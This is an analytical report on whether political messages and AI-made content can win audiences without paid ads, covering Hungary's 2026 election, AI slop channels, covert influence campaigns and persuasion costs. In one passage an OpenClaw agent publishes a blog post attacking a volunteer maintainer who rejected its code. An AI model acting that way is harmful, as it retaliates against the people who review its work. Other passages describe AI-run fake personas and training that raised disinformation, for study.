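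Small parties may have suffered most. Magyar Jelen reports that László Toroczkai, the leader of the far-right party Mi Hazánk, complained after the election that campaign events were far harder to hold without Facebook ads to announce them. He was disputing the result at the time, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. Facebook had also banned him personally some years earlier, so the advertising ban was not his only handicap there. But his complaint makes sense, because few people share a notice about a village hall meeting, and an ad can reach everyone who lives nearby.

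The message mattered as well as the money. CHESNO and a partner organization analyzed 138,800 posts that 72 Hungarian Facebook pages published between 1 January and 6 April 2026. About 6,800 posts on peace marches and other rallies drew more than 17 million likes. Posts about Ukraine and its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whom Fidesz presented as a threat, were almost as numerous but had a third of the reach. Pro-government pages posted heavily on both subjects, so access to large pages cannot easily explain the difference. However, rallies took place on a national holiday, when people would have had their own photographs and memories to add.

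### Interactions are not reach

Political Capital concluded from Tisza candidates' higher reactions that they had "reached a broader audience organically". That may be true, but reactions alone don't show it, because a politician with devoted supporters can get more reactions without reaching more people. Figures from MCC Brussels (2026), if correct, suggest that Magyar's lead in interactions in the last week of March came almost entirely from how viewers responded rather than from more views. It counted about 2.02 million video views for Magyar and 1.95 million for Orbán, but 825,000 interactions for Magyar and 267,000 for Orbán.

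MCC Brussels belongs to a Hungarian college with close ties to Orbán, and it published the figures three days before the vote to support a complaint against Facebook. The figures imply that 41% of Magyar's viewers interacted with the videos, which is far above normal, so the interactions may include those on photos and text posts. Telex reported that Res Futura, a Polish research group, credited Magyar with nearly 16 million video views within days at around the same time. The two counts may cover different videos or define a view differently. Nobody can say with confidence who reached more people until Meta publishes reach figures for both men.

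Magyar's popularity can explain much of the difference in response. Republikon Intézet's *Politikusok népszerűségi mutatói* (2025), a poll analysis from that November, found that 50% of Hungarians liked Magyar and 23% liked Orbán. If both men's posts reached a typical cross-section of Hungarians, and people reacted only to politicians they liked, Magyar would get 2.2 times as many reactions as Orbán from the same reach. The gap in MCC Brussels's figures was about three to one, so a modest difference in enthusiasm would account for the rest.

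The calculation simplifies, because real audiences are not a cross-section of the public and people also react in anger. Age probably added to Magyar's advantage. Komuves reports an early 2026 poll in which 67% of Hungarians under 30 supported Tisza and 8% supported Fidesz, and Orbán was trying to mobilize mostly older supporters. Still, the calculation shows that Magyar could get far more likes without Facebook favoring him.

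Magyar's popularity may have come partly from Facebook, where he first found an audience. But he also toured the country for two years, often visiting places where Fidesz was strong. People who met him in a village square could go home and like his next post, in which case the online response would be partly a result of the tour.

### The complaint about pages and profiles

Orbán's supporters had a different explanation. Orbán used a Facebook page, the kind of account Facebook offers to organizations and public figures, while Magyar used a personal profile. MCC Brussels argued that Facebook treats pages as political actors and restricts their reach, but does not apply these restrictions to profiles. Zaikova's *Orbanʼs government accuses Facebook of influencing Hungaryʼs parliamentary elections* quotes a government spokesman as saying that the algorithm "actually works against the ruling party".

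Pro-Orbán actors accused Meta of interfering in Hungarian elections, which Meta denied. Zaikova reports that Meta said its algorithms do not distinguish between types of account. Meta also said there were "no restrictions" on Prime Minister Orbán's accounts and that it had removed none of his posts. The fact-check *Pro-Orbán actors accuse Meta of interference in Hungarian elections* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) found no evidence for the accusations.

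Magyar did use a profile, which the research tool for the other politicians' pages did not cover, so Burai and colleagues had to copy his posts by hand in 2024. As part of the complaint, MCC Brussels pointed out that the gap between the two men coincided with tighter EU enforcement before the 2026 election. But Magyar was already ahead in June 2024 with the same kind of account, so a change in 2026 cannot explain how the lead began.

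A steady advantage for profiles could explain some of it, and Meta's denial does not rule one out. A model can learn to favor profiles without an explicit rule, just as X's model might learn to favor accounts with paid badges. Researchers could test this by publishing the same posts from matched pages and profiles and comparing how many people each one reached.

MCC Brussels also reported that page owners could see comments on 6,509 of 6,607 posts by Fidesz candidates but ordinary users could not, and that this did not happen on opposition pages. If accurate, this was an unusual problem and Meta should explain it. The cause might have been a technical fault, or filters that hid comments from suspicious accounts. Hidden comments could reduce the discussion under a post, but MCC Brussels did not show that they reduced the posts' reach.

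Earlier evidence suggests that much of Magyar's support was real. In April 2024, Magyar asked followers to copy five questions for the prime minister into the comments on government pages. Political Capital's *Spread the word in the comments, please!* found that at least 396 users did so, posting them 2,029 times on 132 pages, including 1,279 times on the first day. Suspicious accounts wrote only a small share of the comments. The think tank could not confirm or rule out bias in Facebook's algorithm, but it concluded that the high number of interactions with Magyar's posts could have arisen organically. People copied the comments by hand, so their spread did not depend on an algorithm recommending Magyar's posts.

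### Estonia's parties adapt

Parties in other EU countries have to decide what to do with the money they used to spend on these ads. Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) describes the plans of Estonian parties, which are preparing for a parliamentary election.

The Social Democrats are posting more often, making more videos, sharing one another's posts and training members to use social media. They are also moving their former Facebook budget to other advertising and have begun a poster campaign in several counties. The conservative party Isamaa plans to invest in better content. Its secretary-general, Andres Metsoja, argued that unpaid posts can work better than ads, which people may ignore during a campaign.

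Isamaa had relatively little to lose, since it and its candidates spent only €35,000 on Meta ads in the last month before the 2023 election, less than several rivals. Metsoja also mentioned that gardening and cooking videos by one party figure, Aivar Koka, are popular. An ad would have let the party choose the message, whereas the videos may make voters like Koka without necessarily teaching them anything about Isamaa's policies.

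### New York's mayoral race in 2025

In the New York mayoral election, Zohran Mamdani faced much more advertising than he could buy. Mamdani, a 33-year-old state assembly member, began the Democratic primary with little support in the polls. His main opponent was Andrew Cuomo, a former governor known to almost every voter.

Fix the City, a group that backed Cuomo, raised about $25 million for the primary, including more than $8 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The Cuomo and Mamdani campaigns were each limited to spending about $8 million, but Mamdani had far less outside help, so Cuomo's side had roughly four times as much money.

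Mamdani made short videos on subjects such as rent and the price of street food, and several drew more than a million views each. He won the primary in June 2025 and the general election in November, when he took just over half the vote and Cuomo, running as an independent, took about 41%.

The race shows that a large advantage in paid reach does not guarantee victory, and that a little-known politician can quickly find a mass audience. It does not show what a candidate could do without money. At the price Ali and colleagues paid for neutral US ads in 2019, $8 million would buy about 650 million impressions, or more than 70 per city resident. Mamdani's campaign bought ads and had a professional video team and tens of thousands of volunteers who knocked on doors.

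Much of the $8 million was public money, because New York gives candidates $8 for each dollar of small donations from residents, up to a limit. Popular videos could help bring in those donations. If a resident saw one and gave $50, the campaign could receive $450 in total. Organic reach may therefore have helped Mamdani pay for ads, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two.

Views also came from people who could not vote in the city. Public view counts are not broken down by location, so a video with a million views might have had 100,000 viewers in New York or 800,000.

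### The US midterms of 2026

Butler's claim that organic attention had overtaken paid media was about the midterms a year later. The main evidence for it is the Democratic National Committee's 13 billion views. Paulina Mangubat, who helped run the committee's social media program, told Karten that the program reached five times as many users as in the 2024 cycle.

The views were spread across many posts. The committee's post insulting a Trump adviser drew 59 million views, less than half of one percent of the total. Mangubat's team posted thousands of times, so the average post probably had more than a million views. This is good evidence that a famous organization can regularly reach large audiences without paying for each one.

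Mangubat credits several changes for the growth. Posts used to need approval from as many as 15 people. Now the team sends a draft to a small group that includes press officers, researchers and lawyers, and publishes it after 15 minutes if nobody objects. The team also launched FactPost, a news account whose name and logo do not suggest a link to the party. Platforms' shift towards recommended posts may also have contributed, though it would have helped other accounts too. The committee had paid staff, a well-known name and millions of existing followers, so its record is weak evidence of what an unfunded newcomer could achieve.

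The views also look smaller beside the nearly $12 billion that Katz reported for political ads in the midterms. At the 2019 price of neutral US test ads, they would have cost a little over 1% of that sum. But the comparison is unfair because the $12 billion covers every campaign and includes television, which often costs more per viewer, while the views belong to a single organization. A fair comparison would need a total for all campaigns' organic views.

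Spending on AI-generated ads points the other way. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million to promote such ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported in November 2026. AI can make videos cheaply, but these advertisers thought it worth paying for people to see them. At the same 2019 price, $187 million would buy about 15 billion impressions, slightly more than the Democratic committee's organic views.

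About 90% of the AI-generated ads came from groups linked to the Republicans, who did badly in the election. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, whatever either side puts online, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show that their posts succeeded or that the ads failed.

### Why a victory does not measure reach

Election results have many causes, and several of them also affect online engagement. Hungarians had lived through 16 years of Orbán's government, corruption scandals and a weak economy. Voters who were angry about this had reason both to like Magyar's posts and to vote for Tisza, so engagement with the posts and support for the party would have risen together even if the posts had changed no votes.

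A candidate who gets more attention online can still lose. In the month before the Hungarian election, 4.16 million posts on X mentioned Orbán and 0.80 million mentioned Magyar, according to Montclair State University's *X inconsistent with voter behavior* (2026). The tone towards the two men was similar, but Magyar won. Many of the posts probably came from abroad, where Orbán was much better known, and Facebook matters far more than X in Hungary.

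Accounts of winning campaigns also leave out candidates who made popular videos and lost. Low spending in ad archives does not prove that a winner's reach was unpaid, because the archives would not record hidden payments like those alleged in Romania.

A better study would ignore who won and compare changes in reach. The EU ban took effect at almost the same time in 27 countries, and it affected politicians to very different degrees. Researchers could group them by how much they had advertised, then calculate:

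effect of losing ads = change in reach among heavy advertisers − change in reach among non-advertisers

Suppose that heavy advertisers reached 60% fewer people in the six months after the ban than in the six months before, while politicians who had never advertised reached 10% more. The loss of ads would then account for a fall of about 70 percentage points, as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Researchers would also need to count posts, because politicians such as Orbán responded to the ban by publishing more, which can hide part of the loss. And they would need Meta to supply the number of people each account reached, since reactions could rise or fall for other reasons.

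## AI-made content and AI-run accounts

The campaigns in Hungary and the United States had staff to make their posts. AI can now do much of that work, so a person with little money can publish thousands of videos, and software can run an account with little supervision. Some AI-made channels have drawn billions of views with no known advertising. Accounts run by AI have rarely attracted large audiences, and the best-known exception had a wealthy and famous supporter.

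### Views of AI-only channels

The largest count comes from the video-editing company Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which covers the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country as of October 2025. Kapwing found that 278 of the 15,000 channels published only "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI content made to attract views or sway opinion. Those 278 channels had a total of 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, as Down (2025) reported in *Going down the tubes*.

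The most viewed channel was Bandar Apna Dost, from India, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations. Its roughly 500 videos had 2.07 billion views, an average of about 4 million each. A South Korean channel, Three Minutes Wisdom, had almost as many views from only 140 videos, most of which showed cute pets defeating wild animals.

Political channels have drawn smaller but still large audiences. The table includes a British count from The Guardian's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025). Two more counts come from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online influence campaigns, in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) and *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025).

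| YouTube channels | Views | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 278 AI-only channels among the most popular in each country | 63 billion | up to October 2025 |
| 26 channels with AI-made news, many about the war in Ukraine | over 1.8 billion | up to March 2026 |
| More than 150 channels attacking Britain's Labour government | 1.2 billion | 2025 |
| AI-made news channels aimed at Canada | over 5 million | up to mid-2025 |

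These totals are small compared with YouTube as a whole. The company said in 2025 that Shorts, its short videos, were getting more than 200 billion views a day, or 63 billion in less than eight hours.

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts it was shown, or 21%, were AI-made. If AI videos got a fifth of all Shorts views, they would get about 40 billion a day, so the 278 channels would be only a small part of the genre. But YouTube has no data on a new user's tastes and may show new accounts more AI videos than it shows other people, and one account is too few to tell whether it does.

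Kapwing started from channels that were already popular, so its figures do not show how many AI channels failed. It also did not check whether any channels had bought ads or fake views. The 26 war-news channels better show how widely reach varies. One had more than a billion views, over half of the total, while the smallest had 13 subscribers. Some videos had fewer than ten views and others had millions. The total may include views from before the AI videos, because a few channels were years old and DFRLab suspects that somebody converted them into content farms in 2025.

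According to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026), YouTube announced in August 2026 that it would change how it counts views, so later counts may not be comparable with these.

AI images were reaching mass audiences on Facebook by 2023. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), by Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, covers 120 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One such image got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters did not seem to realize that the pictures were artificial.

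Most of these successes were entertainment, and most of their makers seem to have wanted money. Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks, found the same AI persona in 154 channels, presenting low-effort videos about gold, silver and investment. Political content was a relatively small part of AI slop in 2026, according to Semafor. These cases show that cheap AI videos can win mass organic reach, but they provide less evidence about whether someone with a particular message could do the same.

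### How YouTube and Meta responded

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting low-quality AI content a priority for 2026 and promised to support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). According to Kapwing data reported by Net Influencer, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos by early that year. Those 16 had 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers. Tubefilter (2026) counts at least 18 such channels and adds that the genre remained prevalent.

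YouTube then made such videos less profitable. In July 2026, it specified that channels would lose their ad revenue if they uploaded, in bulk, repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative videos, or videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive issues, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026). In December, it stopped paying out music subscription revenue for fully AI-made songs, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*. The streaming service Tidal had banned AI music a week earlier, according to Kotzer (2026) in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*.

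A channel that loses its ad revenue can still reach people. YouTube has been testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop, and these surveys could affect reach more directly than demonetization if the results feed into recommendations. But Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that people who make videos without showing their faces complain that the crackdown penalizes them too.

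YouTube often acted only after the videos had found an audience. The Canadian channels had over 5 million views by the time it did, and 23 of the 26 war-news channels were still active in March 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* that some channels also spread false stories about disorder in states run by Democrats, and that President Trump shared one of the stories. California Governor Gavin Newsom's team counted more than 700 account removals between January and August.

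In September 2026, YouTube terminated 20 channels on which paid actors posed as independent political commentators, a day after *Semafor* published an investigation (Tani and Massara, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*). The scripts appeared to be written by AI language models. The people behind the channels seemed to want views and ad revenue rather than political results, according to Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing*. A founder of the company involved claimed 2,500 organic videos a week and billions of views a month in promotional posts quoted by Digiday. These promotional claims are weak evidence, and the views were not free because the actors were paid.

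In July 2025, Meta said that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reposted other people's work would lose income and reach, and that it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. Those rules targeted copying and spam rather than AI, and two months later Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos.

### AI music without recommendations

The French streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. In October 2026, it reported receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

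Even that figure overstates how much people chose to listen to AI tracks. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, typically because someone used software to play the songs and collect royalties. If the same share applied in October 2026, real people listening to AI tracks would account for only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

The gap between uploads and streams does not by itself measure the effect of Deezer's policy, because streams also go to decades of older music and most new songs by humans also find few listeners. A fairer test would compare new AI tracks with new human tracks by equally unknown artists, with and without recommendations. Still, the contrast with YouTube fits the view that AI content gets most of its large audiences from recommendations, and that producing more of it adds little reach without them.

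### The Internet Research Agency's ads and unpaid posts

Covert campaigns could reach large audiences through unpaid posts before generative AI existed. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St. Petersburg, ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US presidential election. Facebook later gave Congress figures for both kinds of reach:

| Facebook, 2015 to 2017 | Ads | Unpaid posts |
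|---|---|---|
| Number | about 3,400 | about 80,000 |
| Americans who may have seen at least one | 11.4 million | 126 million |

The unpaid posts may have reached 11 times as many people as the ads, which cost only about $100,000. But the ads helped the unpaid posts, because many ads invited people to follow the agency's pages. People who did would then have seen later posts without the agency paying to show them.

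The agency spent more on staff than on ads. According to a 2018 US indictment, the wider operation, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016. That was over 12 times the agency's total spending on Facebook ads. Hundreds of employees wrote posts, made images and managed accounts. AI could now do much of this work, so a similar campaign might cost far less, but it would still have to attract followers.

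The total of 126 million also makes the campaign look more prominent than it was, because it includes anyone who scrolled past a single post in two years. Facebook estimated that the agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 posts in American users' feeds.

Gregory Eady and colleagues measured exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter by linking survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the accounts they followed (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, 2023). One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and people who strongly identified as Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about four posts a day in their feed from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

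Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign's posts and changes in people's attitudes or voting. Their data covered posts that could have appeared in people's feeds, whether or not people read them, and a survey of this size could miss small effects. But most of the campaign's posts reached people who already agreed with it, which limits what it could have achieved.

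### Covert campaigns that used AI

AI companies can observe some newer campaigns directly because the operators use their models. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a policy response or violence. In May 2024, OpenAI described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which scored above 2.

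In August 2024, OpenAI stopped an Iranian campaign that wrote articles and comments about the US election. Most of the campaign's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the deceptive activity with the widest reach on social media was a hoax about AI, in which someone faked a post to make an X account look like a Russian bot that used ChatGPT. A Russian campaign before the German election had one of the larger audiences, with about 27,000 followers on an X account, according to a June 2025 report.

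In April 2025, Anthropic described a company that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The company used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. It used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should like, share or reply to other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. The operator seems to have preferred long-term relationships to sudden popularity, so the lack of viral posts does not mean the campaign failed.

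These reports probably underestimate what AI can do for a covert campaign. The companies see only the operations they catch, and careless operators may be easier to catch and worse at finding an audience. The companies also have an interest in showing that misuse of their products had little effect. All these cases date from 2024 and early 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) found that one Russian-linked website published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted OpenAI's software, and that survey participants found these articles as persuasive as its earlier ones. The study did not show that the site's audience grew in proportion to its output.

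### Accounts run by AI agents

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own, such as by publishing posts, rather than only answering questions. The most successful AI agent on social media is probably Truth Terminal, a crude and eccentric persona that Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, launched on X in 2024. Ayrey trained the model and approved its posts. That July, the technology investor Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in Bitcoin after an exchange with the account. In October, an unknown person launched a cryptocurrency based on one of the account's running jokes, and the account endorsed it. The currency's market value peaked at more than $1 billion, and by 2025 the account had more than 200,000 followers.

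Truth Terminal shows that an AI persona can attract attention and money without buying ads. But Andreessen gave it publicity that few newcomers could get, and people who bought the cryptocurrency had a financial reason to promote the account. Some of the reach that looked organic may therefore have resembled hidden paid reach.

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, has tested agents with more freedom. In April 2025, it gave several models their own computers, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. They raised about $2,000, with suggestions from online visitors. The agents later wrote a story and organized a public reading of it in a San Francisco park, where 23 people came and a human volunteer helped. Sage paid for the computing, and the agents sought publicity mainly through emails and social media posts. The audiences were tiny, but these early agents often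 struggled with ordinary websites.

AI accounts can also join conversations that already have an audience. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users did not know AI had written them. The comments won more than 100 of the awards that users give when an argument changes their view. The researchers bought no ads and checked each comment before posting it. After they revealed the experiment, Reddit and many users condemned it as unethical. The comments persuaded people who had asked for counterarguments, one thread at a time, so the experiment is poor evidence of mass reach.

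Two cases from early 2026 involved OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer. In January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network on which agents post and humans watch. It soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them and that humans could post as agents. Many of the humans watching found the site through news stories or screenshots shared on other networks. Meta bought Moltbook in March.

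In February, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's anonymous owner later said they had given it little direction. The post cost almost nothing and became known around the world, but mainly because Shambaugh wrote about it and journalists covered the story. They were interested because an AI agent attacking a person was new, so later agents may not get the same attention.

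### Training language models to win an audience

If AI accounts do badly because their posts are dull, training might help. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that an audience would prefer. Each model wrote two posts about the same news article. An OpenAI model simulated twenty users with different personalities, who each explained their reactions and chose the post they liked better. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the users' comments.

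The second version beat the untrained model in 57.5% of contests for Qwen and 52.4% for Llama, where 50% would mean no improvement. These gains came from one round of training on about 1,000 articles.

The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation also rose, from 1.66% to 4.79%, although it was instructed to stick to the facts. For example, after an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, a trained model gave the number as 80. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training for popularity does not always increase falsehood. But harmful content became more common in most comparisons, which covered both models, two training methods and five kinds of such content in posts, sales pitches and campaign messages.

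The simulated audience is a serious limitation because its members were all versions of a single AI model, and their tastes may differ from those of real people. El and Zou tested this with people only for sales pitches, not for social media posts. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

The simulated users also saw every post, so the experiment measured which post they would choose, not whether either would reach them. In the seed-audience model, such training might raise the number of new viewers each viewer brings in, but it would not supply the first viewers.

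### The case that distribution is the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that cheaper production will make little difference. Misinformation was already cheap to produce and plentiful before generative AI, and most of it went unnoticed. The average internet user saw very little, while a small group of committed partisans and people who distrust institutions sought it out. More misinformation would matter only if these people wanted more than they could find. People also have limited time to read posts, however many are added.

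They give a similar answer to the worry that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. People in wealthy democracies get most of their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would rarely see the improved falsehoods. AI can also improve reliable news. For misinformation to gain an advantage, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. They also argue that "the cost of reaching people", not the cost of writing to them, remains the bottleneck for messages tailored to each person. Simon and Altay make the same general case about voting in *Generative AI and elections*.

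The argument explains why most AI-assisted campaigns found few viewers, but much of its evidence concerns people who looked for misinformation or followed accounts that shared it. A feed like TikTok's shows people videos they have not asked for, so a false video may spread without any prior demand for its claims.

The second weakness is that a limit on total attention does not limit each competitor's share. Even if AI left the total amount of misinformation unchanged, one group that used it well could still take viewers from others. The argument is therefore a better guide to the total amount of misinformation than to the reach a single capable group could gain.

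### What it costs to get people to listen

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost of the bottleneck in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They divide persuasion into two steps, getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. In two experiments with about 10,400 Americans, conversations with a chatbot changed views about as much as videos by human advocates, including real campaign ads. Five weeks after the first experiment, support for the policy was about 5 percentage points higher than it would have been otherwise.

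They then tested how much it cost to get real people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads, and 55 people started a conversation, at about $3.63 each. Computing added 5 cents. If one conversation in 20 persuades somebody, the cost per persuaded voter is:

($3.63 + $0.05) / 0.05 ≈ $74

Almost 99% of the cost went on finding someone willing to talk. Offering people $1 reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated the cost for ordinary video ads at $100.

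The comparison favors the chatbot because Chen, Kalla and colleagues assumed that its effect in real life would be as large as in the experiment, but that a video ad would have only 1% of its experimental effect. That was the lowest estimate any of their 12 experts gave. The median estimate was 14%. If that is right, and ads still cost $50 per thousand impressions, video ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

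Chatbot persuasion was also hard to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active US users, so reaching all of them would persuade around 5,500 people. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad that offered $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing that ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 people, and perhaps fewer if a campaign ran the ads instead of a university.

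Models have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that they changed attitudes more than standard campaign ads did. This makes it easier to persuade people but not to find them. If a chatbot became twice as persuasive, the cost would fall from $74 to $37, and nearly all of it would still be spent on finding people to talk to.

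The study tested only chatbots whose users arrived through ads or payments. Other uses of AI, such as filling social media with posts, might be cheaper, according to the study. Organic reach would remove the ad cost, but a short video may persuade far fewer people than a conversation would.

### Better posts and more of them

AI could make it easier to win reach by producing posts that people want to watch and share. Recommendation algorithms and sharing both favor engaging posts, so production and distribution are less separate than the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier implies. The billions of views for AI-made channels support this view. But the improvement that El and Zou measured was modest, and human creators can use the same tools, so nobody would gain an advantage if everyone's posts improved equally.

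Whether better AI-made content gains more reach depends partly on what a platform's rules target. YouTube's rules mostly concern repetitive or manipulative videos, so an engaging and original AI video could still spread. Deezer excludes fully AI-made songs from recommendations regardless of quality, so a better song would gain much less there. X doesn't define its "slop" label, which could have either effect.

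AI also makes it cheaper to make many attempts, which raises the chance of at least one hit if the attempts are reasonably independent. The war-news channels seem to have worked this way. DFRLab notes that many of their videos failed to attract viewers, but each cost so little that the channels could afford the failures.

Platforms can limit mass-produced content more easily than they can limit good posts. Mass production leaves similar scripts, voices and images across many accounts, and YouTube's rules against repetitive content apply to it. A platform can also stop many accounts with one decision. When YouTube acted on 13 channels that *Semafor* had named, it removed seven related channels as well.

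### Learning and earning from a first audience

An AI system could also learn from each post faster than a human team. The war-news channels changed topics together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and later to Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which topics drew the most engagement, but the channels may also have been following the news.

But a creator needs some reach to learn from real people. Suppose 7% of viewers like one style of video and 5% like another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, a creator needs about 2,200 viewers for each style, or 11 videos of each if every video gets 200 views. An AI system could make them in a day, although differences between individual videos would raise the number needed. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 5.5% versus 5%, would take more than 31,000 viewers per style, or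 about 156 videos of each.

Simulated audiences like El and Zou's could provide some feedback without real viewers, but that feedback would be only as good as the simulation. Removals slow learning too, because an account that is taken down loses its followers and the recommender's record of it. If platforms ranked videos by viewer surveys, fast learning would at least favor videos that people value rather than clickbait.

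The last reply is that an AI account could earn money from its first viewers and spend it on reaching more. In its annual letter for 2026, YouTube said it had paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) features a creator of AI videos about an adventurous kitten. Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost could earn $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views.

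At the price of the neutral US test ads from 2019, $2 buys about 160 impressions. A channel that spent all its earnings on ads would add only about 16% to its views in the first round, so this income alone could not sustain rapid growth. Kapwing's rate may also be much too high, because it relies on general estimates of what YouTube pays, and creators commonly report only a few cents per thousand views for Shorts. At 5 cents, a thousand views would pay for about four ad impressions.

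A very popular channel could still earn a useful sum. If Kapwing's estimate of $4.25 million is right, that income would buy roughly 340 million impressions, which the owner could use for a different message at a time of their choosing. Harmless videos with unpredictable organic reach could therefore fund predictable paid reach. Truth Terminal's $50,000, which came from a donor rather than from advertising, would have bought about 4 million impressions.

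YouTube's 2026 rules weaken this reply more than the others, because they cut off ad revenue for mass-produced videos and for AI characters who discuss sensitive subjects. The rules would matter less to someone who wanted to persuade people and did not need the income. Platforms also pay people and companies, so an AI system acting without human help would have difficulty collecting the money. In the 2026 midterms, human-run campaigns and their allies paid to promote AI-generated ads.
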